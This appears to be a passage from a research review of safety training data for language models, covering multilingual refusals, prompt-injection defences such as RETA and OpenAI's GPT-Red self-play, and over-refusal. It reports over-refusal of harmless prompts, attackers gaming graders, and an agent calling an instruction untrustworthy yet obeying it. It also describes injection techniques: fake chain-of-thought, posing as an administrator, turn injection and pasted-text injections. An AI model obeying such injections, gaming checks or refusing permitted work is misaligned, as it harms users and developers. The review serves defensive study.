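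These results probably make transfer from English look easier than it is. The models had learned to refuse in several languages before someone removed that behaviour, so a few thousand English pairs may have restored it rather than taught it from scratch. Training in English also reduced the share of the 8B model's answers that were in the language of the question, by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English keeps the ASR low, but the person who asked may not understand it. The 70B model nearly always answered in the right language, though it failed to do so more often in the smaller languages.

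### Translation, native writing and transfer

Translation is the cheapest way to add data in a new language, but the results depend on checking it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviews 50 studies. In one on Hindi, 40,000 filtered translations worked as well as or better than 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another, researchers trained multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, and jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points when they didn't filter out ambiguous refusals. For preference pairs, the most important check is whether the rejected response is still harmful after translation, since the Hausa silver pairs apparently failed this check.

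The argument for native writing is mainly that translation leaves things out. A translated English dataset is unlikely to mention *hundi*, the money-transfer network that Islam and colleagues found almost entirely missing from English safety data, or the indirect ways people talk about suicide in Hausa. However, none of the four training studies here used natively written safety data, so they can't show how much safer it would make a model than the same amount of good translation. The closest evidence in the review is that a safety classifier trained on culturally adapted data in nine languages did better outside English than classifiers trained on translated English data. Until someone runs the equivalent test on a chat model, native writers are probably most valuable for test prompts and for harms with no English counterpart.

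Transfer from English is a sensible first step when the model already refuses well in English and writes the other language competently, as Llama did after self-distillation. It doesn't add protection against harms that the English safeguards miss. When a model can't yet answer coherently in the language, like Qwen3 in Swahili, training on ordinary text in that language may be more useful than training on more refusals. The model could then be tested for safety again once its answers are coherent.

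## When the added attacks are too alike: the RETA experiments

In the cases so far, the harmful request comes from the user. An AI agent that reads email, browses the web or opens files also reads text written by strangers, which may contain instructions aimed at the agent. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to send the user's contacts to an outside address. That instruction is a *prompt injection*, and the agent should ignore it and write the summary.

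The agent should not refuse here, because the user has asked for nothing improper. If an agent stopped work at every suspicious sentence, anyone could disable it by planting one where it would look. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports ASR together with the share of user tasks that the agent completes, both with and without an attack. A drop in that share is the counterpart of over-refusal.

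The injected task may also be harmless. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, give the example of an injection that makes a customer-support bot recommend a competitor. The action is wrong only because of who asked for it, so a list of harm types doesn't help much to divide prompt injections into regions. It is more useful to divide them by how the attacker builds the hidden instruction, for instance by posing as the user or imitating a system message.

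The same training methods apply to prompt injection with few changes. Some defences use DPO on pairs in which the chosen response ignores the injection and the rejected one follows it. Thin data is a problem here too, because developers have usually taken the training attacks from a handful of hand-written templates.

### A better average and one worse family

In a pilot experiment from June 2026, He and colleagues tried to fill the gaps with RL-Hammer, an automated attacker from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). The attacker earned a reward only when the target model, Qwen3 4B, completed both the injected task and the user's own task. They had each successful attack's transcript rewritten as a safe demonstration, added these to demonstrations based on fixed templates, and trained the model with SFT.

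They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. They kept five families of fixed attacks, with 420 attacks each, out of the training data. They ran an adaptive attack, a genetic search, on only a subset of 40 cases.

| Measure | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, average of the five families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| ASR, the InjecAgent family alone | 25.7% | 30.7% |
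| ASR, genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User tasks completed under fixed attacks | 44.5% | 40.8% |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The training helped overall but made the model worse against one family of attacks, where 21 more of the 420 attacks succeeded. He et al. attribute this to a lack of variety in the training attacks. Like other attackers rewarded only for success, RL-Hammer had settled on what worked, and its attacks clustered around two templates, ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow. A model trained on these attacks could learn to look for signs of the two templates and to trust text that lacks them. In the TRIDENT study, training on past-tense requests alone similarly left a model slightly more vulnerable to attacks that use personas.

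The average probably overstates how well the training generalised. ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow are two of the five "unseen" families, so the model had trained on attacks much like them. The mean ASR of the four families other than InjecAgent fell from 35.2% to 16.8%, but the study doesn't report their results separately. If training had stopped every attack in the two familiar families, the other two would have averaged 33.7%, only slightly below the 35.7% they averaged before training.

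The pilot also doesn't establish that narrow data caused the harm. It compares the trained model with the untrained one, not with a model trained on the fixed templates alone, so the rise on InjecAgent could come from those templates. It could also come from fine-tuning that damaged the model more generally, as the 12-point loss on ordinary tasks suggests. The result is from a single run, and a difference of 21 attacks could be partly chance. The pilot gives a good reason to check each region separately after training, but it is weak evidence about why this one got worse.

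### A dictionary of attack strategies

He and colleagues' remedy is to pay the attacker for using strategies it hasn't used before. Their full method, RETA, works like this:

1. The attacker writes an injection, and an untrained copy of the target model attempts the user's task with the injection in its path. If the injection works, it goes into the training set.
2. A small language model names the strategy behind the injection and writes a short explanation. One strategy is to pretend that the current task has finished and then reset the agent's instructions. Another is to disguise the injected request as an item on a to-do list.
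3. The program turns the explanation into a vector and tries to rebuild that vector from a few entries in a dictionary of 32 basic strategies.
4. A judge model reads the entries that contributed most, up to five of them, and rates how fully they explain the new strategy, from 1 (hardly at all) to 5 (completely).
5. The attacker receives a reward for success and a smaller bonus for a low rating.
6. Every 50 training steps, the program learns the dictionary again, after adding the strategies of successful attacks that rated 1 or 2.

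The dictionary comes from *dictionary learning*, an older technique for describing many vectors with a few reusable parts. If the columns of $X$ are the embedded explanations, it looks for a dictionary $V$ and a table of weights $A$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert X - VA \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert_1,$$

with the length of each dictionary entry capped at 1. The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second makes it costly to use many entries at once, so near-copies end up sharing an entry, while an attack that mixes two strategies can draw on both.

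If the judge's rating is $s$, the bonus is

$$1 - \frac{s-1}{4}.$$

An attack rated 2 earns a bonus of 0.75. If it succeeds, its strategy enters the archive, and after the next refresh the same strategy should get a higher rating and a smaller bonus. Active Attacks gets a similar effect by retraining the target model so that old attacks stop working. RETA changes the bonus instead, which avoids retraining the target during the search.

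The bonus doesn't guarantee a balanced training set, because a familiar attack still earns the reward for success and enters the training set every time it works. The system also relies on a model with only 1.7 billion parameters to name the strategies. If that model described one strategy in two ways, the second description could look new.

### Runs with and without the bonus

To test the bonus, He and colleagues ran the attacker twice and divided each run into five phases of 50 steps. They trained a fresh model on the attacks from each phase and tested it on ChatInject, a family of attacks that imitates the special formatting of a chat. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well a fixed dictionary learned from the pilot's attacks explained the attacks in each phase.

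| Run | Explained by the pilot's strategies, phase 1 | Phase 5 | ASR on ChatInject, phase 1 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20% | 25% |
| With the bonus | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50% | 20% |

The attacks moved away from the pilot's strategies when training included the bonus and closer to them when it did not. This difference is close to what the bonus directly rewards, so it mainly confirms that the training worked as designed.

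The ASR figures are weak evidence. ASR fell from 50% to 20% in the run with the bonus and rose from 20% to 25% in the other, so the runs finished only five points apart. The lowest ASR reported for the run with the bonus only matched the other run's starting point. The 30-point gap between the models trained on the first-phase attacks is also hard to explain by variety, since those attacks were about equally familiar (0.797 and 0.777). If two similar sets of attacks can produce a gap that large, the five-point gap at the end could easily be noise. Several repeats of each run would be needed to tell. It would also be more useful to compare models trained on the pooled attacks from each whole run, because RETA trains on the pool.

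### Six adaptive attacks on the full system

In its second stage, RETA trains the model to reason before each action by pointing out any text that tries to redirect it, then checking that its next action follows from the user's task alone. After some SFT to teach this format, reinforcement learning rewards the model for ignoring the injection, finishing the user's task and, with less weight, reasoning soundly. Training used shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks, so the test tasks were new to the model.

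He and colleagues tested RETA with six adaptive attacks. Three search for better wording, and three train an attacker model for each case. The strongest published baseline was MetaSecAlign, an earlier defence that also works by fine-tuning.

| Model and defence | ASR, adaptive attacks | User tasks completed under adaptive attack | ASR, fixed attacks | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
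| Qwen3 4B, none | 32.1% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 61.9% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 3.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 2.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 14.2% | 47.1% | 13.5% | 48.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 2.7% | 46.4% |
| RETA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 1.8% | 45.4% |

RETA has the lowest ASR in every comparison, and no adaptive attack succeeded against it more than 7.5% of the time. But each attack covered only 40 cases per model, so the averages come from just 240 attempts. On Qwen, 7 attempts succeeded against RETA and 30 against MetaSecAlign, but RETA completed 32 fewer user tasks. On Llama, 9 attempts succeeded against RETA and 12 against MetaSecAlign.

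The attackers also seem rather weak. The researchers chose the 40 cases because at least one simple fixed attack had beaten the untrained model on each of them, but the adaptive attacks beat that model only 32.1% of the time on Qwen and 14.2% on Llama. The highest ASR against MetaSecAlign in these tests was 25%, whereas *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an earlier study in which adaptive attackers beat MetaSecAlign at least 95% of the time. RETA might do much worse against attackers that strong.

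Both models are also small by current standards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. A model that already resists attacks this well has far less room for gains like those measured on Qwen3 4B.

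In the remaining failures that He and colleagues examined, the RETA-trained model sometimes wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but then carried it out, perhaps because the reward depends on the whole run and never checks that an action matches the reasoning before it. In other cases, the model rejected information that the user's own task required. The reasoning also made Qwen slower on office tasks without any attack, which took 11.3 seconds instead of 4.4 and nearly twice as many tokens.

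### Varied attacks or better reasoning?

RETA changes both the attacks and the way the model responds to them. Several partial versions, all based on Qwen3 4B, help separate the effects of these two changes.

| Training | ASR, five fixed families | ASR, genetic search | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on fixed and RL-Hammer attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| The same, with reasoning | 4.19% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
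| Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| RETA's attacks, without the reasoning reward | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | 2.90% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

The top two rows use the same narrow attacks, so reasoning alone seems to have cut the ASR on fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.19%. Narrow data did much less damage when the model learned to compare its actions with the user's request, which makes sense because the request stays the same no matter how the attacker words the injection.

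The next two rows suggest that better attacks help about as much. Replacing the fixed templates with RETA's attacks lowered the ASR of the genetic search from 50.0% (20 of 40) to 17.5% (7 of 40). However, He and colleagues don't say whether the two training sets were the same size, and fixed templates are an easy baseline to beat. A more informative comparison would train the defender in the same way on attacks that RL-Hammer found without the bonus. They don't report one, so how much the variety of the attacks contributes to the finished system remains unmeasured.

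Two models, one trained on narrow attacks with reasoning and the other on RETA's attacks without the reasoning reward, have the same ASR on the fixed attacks (4.19%) and completed the same share of user tasks under those attacks (51.2%). An exact match on both measures over 2,100 attacks is unlikely, especially as the models differ on the other tests, so the researchers may have entered one model's results twice. If they did, the main evidence for separating the two effects would be the genetic search, which has 40 cases.

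The choice of training algorithm also mattered. With the rest of the pipeline unchanged, four reinforcement-learning algorithms produced ASRs from 2.4% to 8.8% on ChatInject. That range is wider than the gap between RETA and MetaSecAlign on the fixed attacks.

### Counting techniques instead of measuring distance

RETA compares attacks by strategy because embedding distance can mislead. Two injections may be worded alike but work differently, or use the same trick in unrelated words. Wen and colleagues also found that attackers rewarded for diversity tend to game the reward, and Damianakis and Psounis note that changes in capitalisation and irrelevant opening words are enough to inflate the distance. Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, scored the diversity of prompt injections by cosine similarity,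 but printed examples alongside the scores because diversity is hard to measure.

In the *SoK* study, Damianakis and Psounis sorted 4,663 injection templates from public benchmarks into a taxonomy of six classes and 34 techniques, then clustered the same templates by embedding. They instructed the embedding model to represent how each text was built rather than the request it contained. Within one benchmark, templates with identical techniques landed in the same cluster 98% of the time. Across benchmarks, they shared a cluster in only 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% of random pairs, because the clusters reflected each benchmark's wording more than the technique. Adding a second source of attacks could therefore greatly raise the average distance without adding any new techniques.

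*AutoPI* (November 2026) offers a simpler measure, *technique coverage*, the share of the 34 techniques with at least one successful attack. A language model labels the techniques in each successful attack from its text alone, in three separate calls, and a technique counts if it is labeled in at least two of them. Rewording an attack therefore doesn't raise coverage unless it changes the technique.

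The attacker with the higher ASR can use fewer techniques, so a developer who chooses a source of training data by ASR alone can end up with less varied attacks. On AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6 35B as the target, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 84.1% of the scenarios with 21 techniques, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI's search, which works through the taxonomy item by item, broke 42.9% of the scenarios with 31 techniques.

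The count is biased towards AutoPI, which writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them. Damianakis and Psounis checked this by comparing 98 successful attacks from each attacker. AutoPI still led, but by less, averaging 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for the next best attacker. The ranking by embedding distance depended on the embedding model, with one putting AutoPI slightly ahead of that attacker and another putting it behind.

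Like any fixed list, the taxonomy misses techniques that nobody has catalogued. Technique coverage also gives full credit for a single success, which is probably too little to train on. The taxonomy is still useful for finding gaps in tests. AgentDojo's templates use four of the six classes, leaving out fictional scenarios and demands for a particular form of answer. The other two benchmarks on which He and colleagues tested RETA hardly use those two classes either, so RETA's low ASR on fixed attacks is almost no evidence about attacks of those kinds.

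It is not yet clear that higher technique coverage produces a safer model, because Damianakis and Psounis have not trained a defender on AutoPI's attacks. The closest evidence they cite is a jailbreak study in which models resisted unseen attacks better when a training set of the same size covered more strategies.

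## Targeted attacks in production training: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported using targeted attacks to train GPT-5.6, one of its main products. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a red-teaming model that OpenAI keeps in-house. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model, and OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

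The work mainly covers two forms of prompt injection. *Indirect* injections appear in material that an agent reads, like the ones RETA defends against. *Direct* injections appear in the user's message and are meant to override the developer's rules, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. *GPT-Red* argues that existing collections of attacks, whether they come from people, prompted models or real incidents, are too small for training because a model soon learns their patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

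### Turning ordinary tasks into attacks

OpenAI already had many tasks for teaching its models to browse the web, read email and write code, and the researchers converted these into adversarial tasks. While the *defender*, the model under attack, works on a task, the program pauses it and lets the attacker edit something the defender is about to read, such as a search result, an email body, a calendar entry, a local file or a function's output. The defender then continues the task.

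The attack can also be an image, such as an advertisement on a web page or a scanned document. If it replaces an image that the task depends on, it has to preserve the facts the user asked about so that the task remains solvable.

This approach covers whatever kinds of work the developer trains its model to do, so it needs no list of harms or attack styles. When the developer adds a new kind of work, new attacks are added too, but the attacks miss any use that has no training task.

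The attacker works under limits meant to match those of a real outsider. It can change one tool response or a small set of unprotected files, but not a user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees only the user's latest message and the text it is replacing. Programs and language models then check the finished attack, including its length and whether it fits the format of the tool's output, and invalid attacks receive no reward. Without these checks, the attacker could win by editing things no outsider could reach, and the defender would train against threats that don't exist.

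Jailbreak tasks, in which the attacker steers a conversation towards a harmful request, have two more checks. One rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for something like a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Hu and colleagues measured a similar property, which they called fidelity, but OpenAI makes it a condition of earning any reward.

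### The self-play loop

The attacker and the defenders train at the same time:

1. The program picks a task, a defender and the place where the attack will go. It gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a password to an outside address.
2. The attacker writes a draft and tries it on the defender, using a tool that returns the defender's actions and comments from judge models. It can revise and test again before submitting a final version.
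3. The program checks that the final attack is valid.
4. It inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point. The earlier test runs don't count.
5. The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

On agent tasks, a defender can ignore the injection and still fail the user's task, so the two rewards are not exact opposites. The reward for finishing the task also discourages over-refusal. For direct injections, a program can often check whether the defender followed the developer's rule, so one side wins and the other loses.

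Jailbreak tasks use a rubric that scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it. The score alone offers less protection against over-refusal, because a flat refusal should always score low, even when a careful partial answer would have been safe.

Attackers do much better when they can test drafts. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over several queries worked more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage was clearest with many queries. In one published run, the trained attacker wrote a program that tested five versions of an attack five times each. In another, it used the tool to work out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

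The attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly during training, as the defender learned to resist one strategy and the attacker found another. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, followed by more complex strategies. In one, which OpenAI calls *fake chain-of-thought*, the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning, and the defender mistakes the attacker's plan for its own.

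The attacker seems to have kept its old strategies during training. Later versions were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. When the researchers instead trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it became good mainly at beating that defender and was more likely to converge on a few strategies.

### One defender or several

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. Adding defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, pushed the attacker towards looking for the weaknesses of whichever defender it faced.

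This should help because an attacker facing several different defenders has more to gain from finding new attacks. Suppose there is only one defender and one trick works on it 90% of the time. The attacker can gain at most ten more percentage points by learning anything else. If there are instead nine defenders, and the trick works 90% of the time on three and 5% on the other six, its average success rate is 33%. Most of the remaining reward then lies in finding attacks that work on those six.

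Active Attacks changes the target between searches, and RETA adds a reward for new strategies. GPT-Red gets varied attacks partly by having several different targets at once. This avoids the need for a novelty measure, which an attacker could learn to exploit, but the defenders must have different weaknesses. A developer with only one model family may find that all of its models are vulnerable to the same attacks.

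To test whether the attacks were tailored to their targets, the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which shows that the attacker adapted to its target. This is weaker evidence of diversity, because two attacks built on the same trick can differ in details that matter to one model and not another. The researchers otherwise judged diversity by reading the attacks. Comparing attackers trained with one defender and with several, using a count such as Damianakis and Psounis's technique coverage, would have shown how much the additional defenders contributed.

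### Three ways to produce the training attacks

The closest that OpenAI comes to comparing targeted with untargeted data is an experiment on a smaller GPT-5-series defender. It used direct injections only, drawn from a dataset called IH-Challenge, in which the attacker writes a message meant to break a higher-ranking rule. The researchers trained the defender against three kinds of attacker:

- a fixed model told to write attacks, with no access to the defender
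- a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks on the defender
- an attacker trained by self-play

The fixed attacker without access to the defender resembles the unsteered generator in the comparison by Liang and colleagues, because it writes attacks for a particular rule without information about where the defender is weak. Access lets the attacker target those weaknesses within each attack, and self-play also lets it carry what it learns from one attack to the next.

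Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender. OpenAI shows this in a graph without quantifying the gaps, so the result is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the benefit. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the three conditions used equal compute. Training the attacker takes far more compute than prompting a fixed one, and a developer could use the extra compute to generate more attacks from the fixed model.

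The tests probably also favour self-play. The score is an average over direct-injection tests, and OpenAI describes six of these. Four use attacks from trained attackers, and a fifth uses attacks from both trained and fixed attackers. The only external test is TensorTrust, a collection of attacks that people wrote in an online game. The Active Attacks tests had the same bias. Separate TensorTrust scores for the three defenders would have been more informative.

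Some of the attacks exploit the grader without harming the user. In one published example, the system prompt bans emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The rule is ambiguous, and the checking program counts Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker wins. In another, the rule requires valid JSON, a structured data format, and the attacker exploits a limit on the model's accuracy by asking for so many nested levels that the defender is likely to lose count of the brackets.

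The researchers say their attackers often used ambiguous prompts of the first kind, and one of the six tests consists of these attacks. A defender can score higher on them by learning how the grader interprets a rule, or by refusing reasonable requests that come close to breaking one. Llama Guard's false alarms caused a similar problem in Active Attacks. OpenAI uses programs as graders, which removes some judgement errors, but a program can still check the wrong thing.

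### How GPT-5.6 did against held-out attacks

OpenAI generated attacks with the finished GPT-Red and mixed them into GPT-5.6's ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how often each attack in a set succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one complete dataset from each kind of agent task, such as web search and function calling, and left out agentic coding altogether.

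The table shows the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted. Some of the figures come from OpenAI's blog post, also called *GPT-Red*.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | 99.95% |
| Fake chain-of-thought | A specialised trained attacker | 95.9% |
| Several tests of developer tools and browsing | OpenAI's own benchmarks | Over 97% |
| Stronger half, held-out datasets and coding | GPT-Red | Over 50%, up to 89% |
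| New search in scenarios from a 2025 competition | GPT-Red | Over 96% |
| Attacks from the same competition | People | 100% |

GPT-5.6 scores lowest on the attacks kept out of training. On the hardest of these sets, it may still fail almost half the time, though the researchers note that mislabelled and ambiguous cases keep any model from a perfect score. These results are much more useful than the 99.95% figure because they show that training on weaker attacks gives some protection against stronger ones, and that this protection extends to coding tasks for which GPT-5.6's training included no GPT-Red attacks.

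Some of that protection could come from testing the attacks on a new model. The stronger attacks worked on an earlier defender, and OpenAI's experiment with nine defenders showed that attacks often fail against a different model. Any new model might therefore resist a fair number of them, even without adversarial training.

OpenAI trained on the weaker half of the attacks, whereas Gupta and colleagues did the opposite and trained on the prompts that failed most often. OpenAI did this to get a demanding test, and did not train a second model on the stronger half. The weaker attacks may have been good enough for training, but the result doesn't show that they make better training data than stronger ones.

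The new search in the competition scenarios avoids the transfer problem because GPT-Red wrote fresh attacks against GPT-5.6 and could test each one before submitting it. Its ASR was still below 4%. OpenAI ran this test without the additional safeguards in its products, so the ASR against a complete product should be lower.

Low attack success rates are good evidence of robustness only if the attacker is strong, and GPT-Red clearly is. In the same scenarios, it found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human red-teamers found one in 13%. GPT-Red's training explains only part of this lead, because GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human rate when it submitted a single untested attack and did much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red also broke a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the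 price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

The 84% figure is the share of scenarios with a successful attack, while the 4% figure is an average over attempts, so together they don't show a fall from 84% to 4%. The share of scenarios in which GPT-Red can break GPT-5.6 could be well above 4%.

GPT-Red also finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6. It could revise an attack within a single search, but its general skills came from practice against models up to GPT-5.5. A harder test would retrain the attacker with GPT-5.6 among the defenders. OpenAI expects GPT-5.6 to help train stronger attackers, which would provide such a test. In Rainbow Teaming, a new search on the repaired Llama 2-chat found many weaknesses that the held-out prompts had missed.

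The human attacks are the most independent test in the table. OpenAI counted one apparent success against GPT-5.6, but a manual check showed that it was a grader error. However, the competitors wrote these attacks for earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

### What GPT-Red's data added to GPT-5.6

None of OpenAI's published experiments isolates the effect of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6. Isolating it would require training a second version of the model without those attacks, or with the same number of attacks from people or a fixed attacker. Another full training run would be very expensive, though a smaller experiment late in training might be affordable.

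On direct injections, OpenAI instead compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1, which had received other robustness training but had not been trained on attacks from a strong automated red-teamer. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks, compared with 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Because the gain is so large and the attack so unusual, training on similar examples probably explains much of the improvement. The broader gains are harder to attribute to such training because the two models differ in many other ways.

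Comparisons with the models in between don't solve the problem, because OpenAI had already trained those models with earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the blog post. The steady improvement from one release to the next fits the view that stronger attackers produce safer models, but it would also appear if each release followed rules better for other reasons.

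The side effects are even less clear. The researchers list over-refusal as something they measure, but the paper gives no results for it. In the blog post, OpenAI says it tested general abilities and over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but it gives no figures. This is plausible for agents, because training rewards them for completing the user's task. Comparing the share of tasks completed with and without an attack, as He and colleagues did for RETA, would be a useful check. For direct injections, the most informative test would use harmless prompts that come close to breaking a developer's rule, since the ambiguous training attacks could teach the model to avoid such prompts.

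OpenAI also gives no results from this work on whether GPT-5.6 answers harmful requests more safely. GPT-Red trained on jailbreaks, but the researchers acknowledge that it trained less on them than on prompt injections, and less on images and multi-turn conversations. The evidence from GPT-5.6 therefore concerns agents that follow the wrong person's instructions. It doesn't show that self-play would fill gaps in data on fraud or self-harm, where the request comes from the user and a refusal may be the right answer.

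OpenAI also used an automatic search to look for *universal jailbreaks* in GPT-5.6, meaning attacks that work across many harmful requests. In the model's system card, the document that describes its safety testing, OpenAI reports spending over 700,000 A100 GPU hours on the search, equivalent to running one of these older Nvidia chips for about 80 years. The search tested the model's safeguards and was separate from the training on GPT-Red's attacks.

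### Rewarding new techniques at Google

Google rewards variety more directly. According to Damianakis and Psounis's description of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the red-teaming system is rewarded for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, not for rewording old ones. RETA's bonus has the same aim. Google doesn't publish its list of techniques or say how many the system covers, so outsiders can't compare its attacks with GPT-Red's.

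One of Google's results shows why a strong general attacker may not be enough. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios. It did worse when the attacker was limited to *turn injection*, which fakes the structure of a conversation, withstanding the attacker in only 36% of scenarios.

The general attacker could also use turn injection, so it must have spent too many of its attempts on other attacks or failed to develop the technique far enough. A test with one strong attacker can therefore make a region look safer than it is, even when the attacker adapts. GPT-5.6's result in the competition scenarios could be misleading in the same way, since GPT-Red chose its own methods there. A practical check would be to run GPT-Red again with instructions to use one technique at a time, and OpenAI reports that it is easy to steer with guidance on strategy.

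### A gap in pasted text at Anthropic

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, such as those from a web search. Early versions then became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into a message, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

When someone pastes in an email and asks for a summary, the email is a stranger's writing, but it appears in the user's message, which the model normally obeys. If all the training attacks appear in tool results, a model can learn that tool results are suspect and that everything in the user's message reflects the user's wishes. The rise on the InjecAgent family in RETA's pilot may have a similar cause, but Anthropic's example involves a frontier model and a clearer difference between the attacks in training and the ones that succeeded.

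The released model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the system card, but Anthropic warns there that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. Some of the weakness probably remains in the released version.

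Counting techniques would not have revealed this gap. Damianakis and Psounis sort attacks by how the attacker builds the text and deliberately leave out where the text arrives, so the same fake administrator's message counts once whether it comes from a web page or from the user's clipboard. The tasks that OpenAI describes for GPT-Red don't obviously cover an innocent user who pastes in a stranger's instructions. In the indirect tasks, the attack is in a tool's output or a file, and in the direct ones, the user is the attacker.

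## Over-refusal and the matching of harmful prompts with benign ones

Training a model on harmful prompts tends to make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Many of the projects that trained on targeted attacks published no over-refusal figures, so it is hard to know how much over-refusal came with their gains in safety.

Harmful prompts contain features that also appear in harmless ones. A request for help emptying someone else's bank account includes ordinary words such as "money", a common opening such as "can you help me", and perhaps a role play. If every training prompt with these features gets a refusal, a model can fit the data by refusing whenever they appear. Adding more red-team prompts of the same kind strengthens this tendency unless the training data also includes harmless prompts with those features.

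### Refusals that attach to single words

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, deliberately produced this effect. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts. In the basic version of the data, the answers to harmful prompts explain what is wrong with the request without using a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist with that request". Each of five other versions adds a stock refusal before the explanation, but only in the 51 or so answers to prompts containing a word chosen for that version. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the models answered, with 50 test prompts per word.

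| Word in the harmless prompt | No stock refusals | Stock refusals for another word (average) | Stock refusals for this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 83.0% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42.0% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

The effect appears for each word, though for "kill" and "money" it is only about three prompts. The middle column is the better baseline because harmless questions about money did worse no matter which word had the stock refusals.

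When Kim and Kim put a stock refusal before every explanation in Llama's training data, the model answered only 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 71% when it trained on the explanations alone and 80% when the explanations named the specific request. Leaving out the stock refusals made the model only slightly less safe. Compliance with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%, while average compliance across four sets of jailbreak-style prompts hardly changed (21% with stock refusals and 20% without). Even a fixed opening that wasn't a refusal, "Thank you for asking!", cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 71% to 44%. The model presumably learns a repeated opening as a standard reaction, which it can then attach to surface features of a prompt. Training sets that pair every harmful prompt with the same sentence, as DataRx's first test did,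 may therefore cause more over-refusal than necessary.

Single words can also affect whether a model refuses a prompt after ordinary safety training. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that eight open models refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

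### Fifteen harmful answers against 300 needless refusals

Suppose a model receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful and 2,000 are harmless but alarming, such as questions about drug doses or killing a computer process. Training on new red-team data cuts compliance with the harmful prompts from 20% to 5% but raises refusal of the harmless but alarming ones from 10% to 25%.

Although both rates changed by 15 points, the model now gives 15 fewer harmful answers (5 instead of 20) and 300 more needless refusals (500 instead of 200). That is 20 more needless refusals for every harmful answer prevented. The share of the model's refusals in these two groups that were correct fell from 29% (80 of 280) to 16% (95 of 595).

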